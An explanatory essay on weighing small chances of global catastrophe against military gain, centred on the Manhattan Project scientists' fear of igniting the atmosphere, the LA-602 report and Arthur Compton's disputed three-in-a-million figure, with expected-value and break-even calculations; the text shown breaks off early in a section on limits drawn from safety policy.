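# The Ethics of Accepting Small Catastrophic Risks for Military Advantage

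## What kind of risk is in question?

Before the United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, some of the physicists who built it worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air and burn away the atmosphere. More generally, suppose a state at war or in an arms race has a project that would give it a military advantage, meaning a better chance of winning, shortening or deterring a war, or of staying ahead of a rival. The project also carries a small chance of catastrophe, meaning an event that would kill a large share of humanity or more. May the state go ahead, and if so, how small does the chance have to be? The question first arose with nuclear weapons and has come up again in arguments about racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work).

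### Five quantities

Any argument for or against such a project relies, openly or not, on five things:

- The chance of catastrophe, *p*. Strictly, this is the chance that the project adds to whatever chance humanity was running already.
- The size of the catastrophe, *L* (for loss).
- The gain if the project works, *G*.
- How much the project changes the chance of that gain, *d*.
- Who bears the danger.

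Most discussion is about *p* and *L*. The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer’s Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn’t the First*, an essay by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, describes the physicists' judgement before the 1945 test as one about a low probability of an immense disaster. Moreno adds that they also had to consider the suspicion that Nazi Germany was on course to build its own bomb. That suspicion bears on how bad a German bomb would have been (*G*) and how likely an American one was to prevent the harm (*d*).

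*d* is easy to forget. Suppose a new weapon would save a million lives by ending a war a year early, but the war has a nine in ten chance of ending that early without it. The weapon then adds at most a one in ten chance of saving a million people, which is a much weaker reason to run a risk than "it would save a million lives". Safety measures can also lower *d*. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver describes how his laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons, pressed in the late 1950s for an extra safety switch on missile warheads. The Army objected that the switch would be one more part that could fail when the warhead was needed.

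The probability *p* depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) counts atmospheric ignition as a real risk in 1945 because people have to base their decisions on the best estimate they have, even though physicists now know that ignition was impossible.

The last item on the list concerns how different people are related to the risk, which no single number can capture. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned into those at risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and one person may belong to more than one group. A general who orders a test and watches it from a nearby trench belongs to all three. When an action might kill everybody, the whole human race is at risk, but the benefit may go mainly to one side in a war and the decision may rest with a handful of officials.

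### Local, global and existential

In 1979 someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax over the neighbourhood. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, give the Soviet figure of 66 deaths, but add that the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The plant was preparing the anthrax for use in missiles, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, so the state brought this disaster on itself in pursuit of military advantage. The disaster was also local, since most of the people who fell ill lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant.

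An all-out nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt, even over centuries. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's future prospects, so the war would qualify if the survivors could never rebuild. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why it is too narrow to define the term as extinction alone. Her examples of what that definition leaves out include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world.

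Her second example matters in wartime, since a government may fear that outcome from its enemy. But how bad such a regime would be for humanity depends largely on whether it is permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an endurable disaster, extremely horrible but one from which humanity could recover. Greaves points out that nobody living under a new world regime could be sure which kind it was, because a tyranny that looks permanent may turn out to be short.

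To compare an existential catastrophe with a global one, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) asks, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, whether it would be far worse if everybody died than if almost everybody did, supposing that the planet stayed fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must be giving great weight to people who would otherwise have lived later. Kent estimates that ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, for the billion years that the Earth has left, would come to 10<sup>17</sup> lives, or ten million times as many as are alive at once. He admits that the estimate is crude, and some theories of how to value future people do not clearly imply that early extinction would be very bad. Two people can therefore agree on every physical fact about a project and still put *L* at figures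 ten million times apart, because they value future people differently.

### Estimates and bounds

A risk estimate is a figure for how probable an event is, while a risk bound is a figure that someone argues the probability does not exceed. The true probability may be far lower than the bound, or zero.

American nuclear weapons provide an example of each. Weaver reports an early study of what would happen if the military loaded its bombs onto planes. It estimated the chance of an accidental explosion at one in five per decade for a hydrogen bomb and at 100 per cent for an atomic bomb. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, which is strong evidence against the second estimate but only weak evidence against the first. In 1968 Carl Walske, the official who advised the US defense secretary on atomic energy, set a bound: the probability that faulty components set off a bomb prematurely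 "shall not exceed" one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. A bomb whose true probability was one in a trillion would meet that standard, as would a bomb that could not go off by accident at all.

Walske's wording also clarified what the probabilities covered. Before 1968, Weaver writes, it was unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, and to one year or a whole lifetime. The difference matters because a bound of one in a billion per bomb guarantees only a bound of one in a hundred thousand for an arsenal of ten thousand bombs.

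An upper bound on a risk is easy to misread. Kent's paper discusses a suggestion that a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States might produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from the observed rate of supernovae that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Their argument is consistent with a true chance of zero, so a reader who takes the figure for an estimate will overstate the danger. But even a small bound may not be enough to justify going ahead. Kent's rule is to ask whether you would still go ahead if you knew that the probability was equal to the bound. If you would not, you need some further argument, such as the theoretical reasons, in the collider's case, for thinking that no such matter exists.

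### Side effects and threats

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall damaged or triggered three of them, and a single low-voltage switch kept the bomb from exploding. An engineer who later reviewed the accident pointed out that switches of this type had sometimes been found in the armed position on other flights, because of shorted wires or human error. Nobody wanted a bomb to explode over North Carolina, and the chance of an explosion gave the United States no leverage over anyone. It was therefore a side-effect risk, which is a danger that a project creates but does not use.

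A threat risk is a danger that someone creates or maintains on purpose because it frightens an opponent. Nuclear deterrence as a whole depends on threat risk. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". A government creates such a risk when it moves nuclear weapons up to a disputed border in a crisis, knowing that it might lose control of events there.

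A simple way to tell the two kinds of risk apart is to imagine the danger gone. If engineers could make it impossible for a crashed bomb to explode, the air force would lose nothing it wanted. If the government at the border could make escalation impossible, and its opponent knew this, the move would lose most of its point. The risks of atmospheric ignition and the Sverdlovsk leak were both side effects. A single policy can involve both kinds of risk, since bombers that fly around the clock to deter an enemy also crash.

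### Expected value

The usual way to combine a probability with a size is to take an expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If parking costs £2, and a driver who does not pay has a one in twenty chance of a £60 fine, the expected cost of not paying is £60 × 1/20, or £3, which is £1 more than the cost of paying. The driver will lose either nothing or £60 on any given day, but someone who skips the fee every day for years will lose about £3 a day on average.

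For a military project, the expected gain is *d* × *G* and the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If both can be measured in the same unit, such as lives, going ahead has a higher expected value than holding back when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

Kent applies the method to the collider. The bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million and the world's population was about six billion, so the bound allows an expected loss of up to 120 lives. He argues that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk at the level of the bound is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the subject for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His concern may have been that the Earth can be destroyed only once, so the losses can't average out over repeated trials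 as a driver's parking fines do. Even so, small probabilities of death must sometimes count, since governments spend money every year on reducing them.

Part of this dispute is about what "risk" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several senses, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expectation value (the probability multiplied by the severity). A physicist who calls the risk tiny and a critic who calls it huge may both be correct, if the physicist means the probability and the critic means the expectation value.

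### Results, rights and authority

Expected value fits most naturally with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Suppose an army wants to store explosives beside a town to shorten its supply line. A consequentialist will ask how many people the depot would probably save and how many it would probably kill, and will count a townswoman's death the same as a soldier's. Someone who judges by rights and duties will also ask whether the townspeople have a claim against living next to explosives, whether they agreed to it, and whether they did anything to lose that claim. On this view, if they still have the claim, it holds even if the depot would probably save more people than it killed.

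Rights of this kind need limits, though. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, starts from the idea that a person with a right not to be harmed should also have a right not to be put at risk of harm, but observes that an unlimited right of that sort would have "entirely implausible consequences". Everyone who drives to work puts somebody at risk. A defender of rights therefore has to explain which risks wrong people. A one in a billion chance of killing everybody is an awkward case for most explanations, because the danger to each person is far smaller than the danger from ordinary traffic, but everyone faces it at once.

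Settling all of this would still leave open who should make the choice. Democratic authority is a right to make binding decisions that comes from giving everyone bound by them an equal say. A town council that votes for a badly planned road has this authority, but a rich resident who builds a better road across other people's land does not. A wartime government may have democratic authority over its own citizens, but a catastrophe would also kill billions of people who never had a vote in that country.

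### Three questions

People who argue about dangerous military projects often conflate three questions: whether taking the risk is wise, whether it wrongs the people it endangers, and whether the person who decided had the right to decide.

Whether a risk is a good bet, whether it wrongs the people exposed to it, and whether the right person decided to take it are separate questions. A weapons test might have a one in a million chance of killing everyone on a neutral island, and an excellent chance of ending a war that kills thousands of people a day. In expected lives, the test is a very good bet, but the islanders may still have a complaint, because nobody asked them and they gain nothing. If every islander volunteered but the war was about to end anyway, the complaint would disappear or become much weaker, but the test would be foolish. If the test was wise and the islanders were willing,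 but a colonel ordered it without telling his government, the fault would be that the wrong person gave the order.

Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, similarly separates the question of who should define and evaluate a risk from the question of when it is acceptable for a society to impose that risk on its members. This distinction is useful when reading critics of the bomb-makers. Moreno's remark that nobody asked the inhabitants of the planet for permission before the 1945 test is about consent and perhaps authority, and it would hold even if the test had been an excellent bet. Kent complains that acceptable levels of catastrophic risk depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists an institution chooses to consult. His complaint is about authority, so it would apply even if those scientists had chosen well.

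Weaver describes a case in which officials treated all three questions as one. An early Defense Department study tried to determine how often the American public would accept an accidental nuclear explosion. The officials assumed that people would tolerate such accidents about as often as major natural disasters like earthquakes, so they recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Those limits may have been sensible, but guessing what people would accept is not the same as getting their consent, and it did not give the officials authority to act on the guess.

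## Did the Manhattan Project accept a chance of ending the world?

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, some of the best physicists alive were worried enough about the bomb setting the atmosphere on fire to check whether it could. In the best-known version of the story, they calculated that their first test had about a three in a million chance of doing so, and went ahead anyway. If that is right, it is about as clear a case as there could be of gambling with everybody's life for military advantage. But the number comes from a Sunday newspaper supplement published fourteen years after the test, and Hans Bethe, who did the first check, always denied that there had been any chance at all.

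### Berkeley, 1942

In July 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, a few theoretical physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer. The group included Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They discussed a second, larger kind of bomb. A fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei such as uranium, would heat a tank of deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) enough to make it fuse and release far more energy. Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air.

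Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer thought it a terrible possibility and went to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked out how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to penetrate each other and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled that this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too when he got back. In a shorter account by John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish". Lestone was discussing the event behind a scene in the film *Oppenheimer*, where Oppenheimer tells General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, that the "chances are near zero". Groves would still be taking a risk if the chances were "near zero", but not if the idea was "rubbish".

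Accounts differ on the date of the lake visit. Philip Ball writes in Nautilus that Oppenheimer took the train from Los Alamos in July 1943. Bethe dated the visit to 1942, as does the philosopher Toby Ord in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The earlier date fits better, since the visit followed directly from the Berkeley discussions. The date matters because a visit in 1943 would mean that the fear had lasted through a year of checking.

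Teller's question was more reasonable than "rubbish" suggests, and Bethe said that Teller deserved credit for it. In 1942 the group thought that a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, which gave them good reason to wonder about nitrogen too. They learned only later that deuterium is hard to ignite even on purpose, though it is a much better fuel than air. Ord adds that the danger appeared only because Teller had started from very conservative assumptions, which made a fire seem more likely than it was.

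The physicists kept working on the problem after Bethe had answered it. At Los Alamos, Teller assigned it to Konopinski. Oppenheimer may have kept it in mind too. In March 1943 he scribbled a list of questions for the new laboratory on the back of a letter. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr reproduces the list in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). One question was what the chances were of initiating thermonuclear (fusion) reactions, and what this would do, though he may have been thinking only of the deuterium bomb.

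### The morning of the test

The first atomic bomb went off in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. Carr writes that hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed at first, but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves. Bethe gave the same explanation and said Fermi did not believe in the danger.

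The bets, sometimes cited as proof that the physicists were unsure, are poor evidence of it because nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. The more serious bets at Los Alamos were about whether the bomb would work at all. Norman Ramsey, a future Nobel laureate, reportedly bet that the yield would be zero. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that his division's part of the bomb would work. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry at the test was that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

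The test's organisers planned for one danger to outsiders, radioactive fallout. They had 144 soldiers standing by to evacuate the surrounding area, and a press release ready saying that a dump of gas shells had exploded. We can infer little from the lack of a similar plan for a burning atmosphere, because the only precaution against that was to call off the test.

One person at the site, James Conant, briefly thought the bomb had ignited the atmosphere. Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, was watching from the base camp, about ten miles away. He had expected a quick flash, but a white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. "My instantaneous reaction was that something had gone wrong," he wrote. People had been joking about the atmosphere burning a few minutes earlier, and the light brought the idea back to him. We can infer little from this about what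 odds he would have given the evening before.

### Why the air does not burn

The fullest public account of the physics is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It compares how fast a patch of very hot air gains energy with how fast the patch loses energy.

The gain would come from fusion. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei each contain seven positively charged protons. Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei would at the same distance, so at ordinary temperatures they never get close enough to fuse. In a hot enough gas, however, nuclei move so fast that some pairs collide hard enough to touch. The short-range forces that hold nuclei together can then rearrange the two into different elements. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that each such reaction released 17.7 million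 electronvolts (MeV), about four million times what a carbon atom gives off when it burns. The fragments hit neighbouring nuclei and heat them, so the reaction might spread like a flame across paper.

A flame goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and very hot air loses heat efficiently through radiation. At these temperatures, electrons have come loose from their atoms, and whenever one swerves past a nucleus it gives off a little radiation, known as bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without warming the next layer. Collisions that pass energy from the nuclei to the electrons therefore add to the heat loss.

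Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists had to guess for their comparison, and they deliberately overstated the danger wherever they were uncertain. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they touched, and that the energy from each reaction stayed where it was released and heated the nuclei first. They also considered other fuels, such as the hydrogen in steam that a bomb might raise from the ocean, and the chance that fragments from one reaction would set off another in fresh nitrogen. They had measurements for two of the likely fragments, neutrons and alpha particles (helium nuclei), whose tendency to react peaked at about a sixteenth of what they had assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. On all these assumptions, the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

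The margin of safety narrowed at very high temperatures. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the ratio of energy losses to gains the "safety factor", and describes as disquieting its fall as the air gets hotter, to low single figures at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946 (republished in 2020), Bethe wrote that the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and that the matter around an exploding atomic bomb is much cooler than that. The margin was therefore narrow only at temperatures thousands of times higher than those inside stars.

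A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature. If the hot region is too small, the fragments escape before they have shared their energy, so the reaction needs a ball of air some 60 metres in radius to start. At most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for raising the temperature, and the physicists concluded that a large enough bomb would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous for its size. A deuterium nucleus has only one unit of charge, so electrons passing it radiate less energy, and more of the bomb's energy remains as heat.

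Even with an enormous bomb, the burning region would cool faster as it grew. Radiation escapes directly from a small ball of hot air, but in a large one it hits electrons on the way out and, on average, takes energy from them. Physicists call these collisions Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had gone to see at the lake. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" predicts that this energy loss would put the reaction out within a few hundred metres.

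### The date and the last page

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so nobody could have relied on it in July 1945. Writers often put it in the wrong year. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) and Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) both place it about six months before Trinity, which makes it look like the safety check that cleared the test.

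Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which would fit Bethe's memory of "one or two very good papers", but no text of it seems to be in circulation. Its number is also doubtful. References call it LA-001, but Gregory Walker's catalogue, *Los Alamos Technical Reports*, lists LA-1 as the *Los Alamos Primer*, the text of Serber's introductory lectures. The reasoning before Trinity was probably much like the reasoning in LA-602, but without the 1943 report we cannot tell how wide a margin it gave or how much of it rested on guesswork.

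The best evidence on that point is a letter that Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945, less than four months after the test. Answering likely questions about the hydrogen bomb, he wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of its igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". This is striking because Teller was the one who had raised the question. It may be partly rhetoric, since he badly wanted the hydrogen bomb and admitting some doubt about the earlier test made his new assurance look more certain. But he was surely right that the earlier argument went further beyond what anyone had measured.

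LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. Its last page says there remains a distant probability that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. It warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and considers an unlimited spread even less likely. But it ends by recommending further work, because the argument is complicated and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

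Scientists routinely close a paper by asking for more research, and this paper concerned bombs vastly larger than the one at Trinity, so it would be easy to make too much of this page. But the paper's exaggerated assumptions could not remove the doubt about other modes of burning. Assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than it does gives a wide margin against the process that was modelled, but shows nothing about a process no one thought of. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. The same passage concedes that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained.

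### Three in a million

None of these documents contains a probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from "The bomb – the end of the world?", an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in the *American Weekly* of 8 March 1959, based on an interview with Compton. According to Kent's summary, Compton had decided not to go ahead with the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved to be greater than that, and calculation then showed that it was slightly less.

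Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the three in a million given by Kent and Nautilus. Kent cites Buck's article directly, so Horgan's figure is probably a slip. People also tend to confuse the limit with the estimate. In Buck's account, Compton set three in a million as the limit, and the estimate was an unstated figure just below it. An honest calculation of something so uncertain would be unlikely to land just under the limit.

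Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". In his view, the analysis does not allow any meaningful statement about probability, because no plausible event could create the conditions for a fire.

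Bethe's explanation changed over time. In 1976 he blamed the interviewer, writing that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. By 1991 he said that the idea had continued to haunt Compton, who never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The accounts differ over who invented the number, but in both it came from someone other than the people who did the physics.

Kent still thinks the figure is revealing, because Compton apparently never corrected the article. If Buck had misreported him, Compton could easily have said so, and he would surely have wanted to clear himself of the charge of gambling with humanity's future. Kent thinks the natural inference is that Compton did say it, and that he believed an actual risk of about three in a million was borderline acceptable in the effort to get the bomb during the war. A risk of that size would have meant thousands of expected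 deaths. Kent notes that readers of the *American Weekly* do not seem to have minded either, as no controversy followed.

The inference is reasonable but not strong, because it rests on Compton's silence and he lived only three years after the article came out. There is also some doubt about how extensively Buck interviewed him. Ball notes that many of her quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had already written in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*. If she took most of her material from the book, the number might be the only new thing Compton told her, or it might be a misunderstanding that nobody corrected.

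In his memoir, Compton recalls thinking at the lake that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Writers often credit this famous line to Buck's article also, but the memoir seems to have had it first. Ord quotes it as Compton's own recollection, by way of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, in slightly different words from Buck's ("run a chance", where she has "run the chance"). The Spectator's *Pax Atomica* (1956) reviewed the memoir more than two years before Buck's article appeared, so the memoir was certainly published first. The line is therefore better attested than the number, although Compton wrote it down some fourteen years after the conversation, when he knew that the air had not caught fire.

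The two statements also don't fit together well. If it is better to be enslaved than to run a chance of ending mankind, then even three in a million should be too much. Perhaps Compton meant a serious chance when he wrote the first and a remote one when he said the second. Or he may never have had a settled rule, and may have used each statement to convey, years later, how grave the moment had felt.

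### Later objections

The worry returned before the United States exploded two bombs, one of them under water, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in the summer of 1946. That March Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the underwater bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He also feared that the public would turn against science if people later found out that the safety assurances had rested on flimsy evidence.

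Bridgman's objection has force only if there is some risk, and Bethe held that there was none, so they were not really answering each other. Only a demonstration that catastrophe was impossible, rather than very unlikely, would satisfy Bridgman. His letter reached Groves but does not seem to have changed the tests. It may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write LA-602, since the timing fits, but no document shows this. Both bombs had already gone off by the date on their report.

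The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story and Compton's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975. He wanted the calculations rerun on a modern computer. Bethe replied the next year that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but thought there were plenty of true reasons to oppose one without adding a false one.

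Dudley more or less got his wish in 1979, when Thomas Weaver (not the Sandia engineer) and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a study of how an atmosphere or ocean would have to differ from the Earth's for a nuclear explosion to spread through it. LA-602, by contrast, examines whether a bomb could ignite the air as it is. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such an explosion under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could, but only if it were ignited by an energy release equal to 20 million megatons of TNT. Carr gives the latest estimate of the Trinity yield as 24.8 kilotons, so that would take about 800 million Trinity bombs.

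This supports Bethe's position much more strongly than anything that existed in 1945. It deals with the general conditions for a spreading reaction, so it answers much of the doubt on the last page of LA-602, but it can't show that people in 1945 were entitled to the same confidence.

### Speer's story about Hitler

Some people who retell a similar German story say that Hitler turned down the atomic bomb because it might destroy the world. The story comes from *Inside the Third Reich*, the 1970 memoir of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer writes that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction could be controlled with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer says Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that the Earth might become "a glowing star" under his rule. At other times, Hitler joked that the scientists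 might one day set the globe on fire, and said he would certainly not live to see it.

Ord notes that this was a different worry from Teller's. Speer was asking whether a fission chain reaction in uranium might continue without end. Such a reaction needs nuclei that neutrons can easily split. Ordinary rock, air and water contain almost none, so the reaction stops when the bomb blows its fuel apart.

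Speer's account does not suggest that Hitler gave up the bomb for this reason. Ball writes that the German physicists doubted they could deliver a weapon in time to affect the war, and that the money and effort went to the V-2 rocket. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* likewise attributes the decision largely to logistics. The story also depends on Speer's memory of private conversations nearly thirty years earlier, and he had reason to care how his years with Hitler looked. At most it shows that the idea of a runaway reaction reached the top of the German government, which treated it partly as a joke.

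### Did anyone knowingly take the risk?

Compton is the only leader of the American project reported to have put the chance of ending the world above zero and gone ahead anyway. The evidence is Buck's 1959 magazine article and Compton's failure to correct it. If Buck quoted him accurately, he knowingly accepted what he believed was a real risk, even though there turned out to be no danger.

For Bethe the answer is no, because he thought in 1942 that ignition was impossible and never gave any sign of changing his mind. Teller's position is less clear. He accepted Bethe's answer at the time, but three months after the test he wrote of "risks" at Trinity, and he signed a report that left open a distant possibility of ignition. With that partial exception, the people who worried most were furthest from the calculation. Compton had not seen it, Bridgman was not a nuclear physicist, and Conant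 was a chemist and administrator.

The leading theorists seem to have gone ahead because they believed there was no chance of igniting the air, not because they had weighed a small chance against the war and judged it worth taking. They were right about the physics, but they also assumed that their own checking was good enough. Ord points out that wartime secrecy kept the calculations from outside review, so they got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper, and that the men checking them wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that the project could at least have had a second team work on the problem independently, or told a few people to make the strongest case they could against going ahead.

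## How should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against the gain?

Compton's figure of three in a million was probably not based on physics, but we can still work out what accepting that much risk commits someone to.

### What three in a million costs

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit of a three in a million chance of killing everyone comes to about 6,900 expected deaths. Most estimates of deaths in the Second World War range from 60 to 80 million over six years, or roughly 30,000 a day. At that rate, the war killed 6,900 people every five or six hours.

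A bomb that was certain to end the war one day early would have saved more than four times as many lives as the 6,900 expected deaths from that risk. If it had only one chance in ten of ending the war early, it would have had to shorten the war by two or three days when it worked to offset the risk. The actual comparison is more complicated. The daily toll may well have been lower by July 1945, when the fighting in Europe had stopped, and the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan that August killed more than 100,000 people, whose deaths count against the gain. Still, 6,900 expected deaths is small compared with the other death tolls involved.

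If future people count, a risk that seemed worth taking looks indefensible. Kent puts the number of future lives at roughly 10<sup>17</sup>, so a three-in-a-million chance of losing them all amounts to 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 300 billion, expected lives lost. At 30,000 deaths a day, the war would have had to last about 27,000 years to kill as many.

The weakest assumption behind the 10<sup>17</sup> figure is about how long humanity will survive. Kent supposes, "optimistically" as he puts it, that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth does. If humanity instead had a one in a hundred chance of dying out each century from causes unrelated to the bomb, it could expect to last about another hundred centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is 10<sup>12</sup> future lives. The expected loss at Compton's limit would then be three million lives, about as many as the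 war killed in a hundred days. Whether the bomb was worth the risk would depend on how long Japan would have fought on without it, which historians still argue about.

Other estimates are much larger than Kent's. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. With that much at stake, a one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of losing it all means an expected loss of a trillion lives. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that, on our evidence, the expected value of humanity's future is plausibly undefined, because the sum of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, never settles on a figure. If so, somebody who relies on expected value alone cannot rank any real option above any other.

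### The break-even probability

A government that fears defeat fears more than a number of deaths, so it helps to have a version of the calculation that doesn't need lives as its unit. The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe at which a project's expected loss equals its expected gain:

break-even probability = (reduction in the chance of defeat × badness of defeat) ÷ badness of catastrophe

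Suppose a weapon would cut the chance of defeat by one percentage point, and defeat would be one tenth as bad as the catastrophe. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. At any lower probability, the weapon is worth building.

Most people would probably be horrified to learn that their government had run a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everybody in order to make defeat slightly less likely. Anyone who is horrified has to reject either the method or one of its inputs. The assumption that defeat would be one tenth as bad as the catastrophe is the input more likely to be wrong. If only the deaths of living people count, and the catastrophe would kill all 2.3 billion, a defeat one tenth as bad is equivalent to 230 million deaths, about three times as many as the whole war caused.

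The table shows the break-even probability for other inputs. The last two rows assume a defeat that costs 100 million lives.

| Badness of defeat relative to the catastrophe | Chance of defeat falls by 1 in 2 | Falls by 1 in 100 | Falls by 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 1 in 4 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One tenth as bad | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million deaths against 2.3 billion | 1 in 46 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 23,000 |
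| 100 million deaths against 10<sup>17</sup> lives | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a trillion |

The two inputs matter equally in the formula, since making either one ten times smaller makes the answer ten times smaller. But people disagree far more about how defeat compares with catastrophe than about how much the weapon reduces the chance of defeat. Moving across a row changes the answer by a factor of 500, while moving down a column changes it by a factor of 500 million. Compton's three in a million is acceptable everywhere in the top three rows, even for a weapon that barely affects the war, and unacceptable everywhere in the bottom row, even for a weapon that halves the chance of defeat. The answer therefore depends mostly on the comparison between defeat and catastrophe, but the military planners who are asked for estimates are experts on the weapon's effect on the chance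 of defeat.

If a weapon would barely change the outcome of a war, that can be enough to decide against accepting a small risk of catastrophe for it. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, and by then Japan had no realistic prospect of defeating the United States. The project made sense in 1942 as insurance against a German bomb, but by July 1945 it needed a different justification, such as shortening the war. Anyone who still relied on the original justification was using an outdated estimate of the gain.

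### Limits taken from safety policy

Kent starts with the risks governments already refuse to accept, rather than with what a project would gain. He then asks how governments would have to treat catastrophic risks to be consistent.

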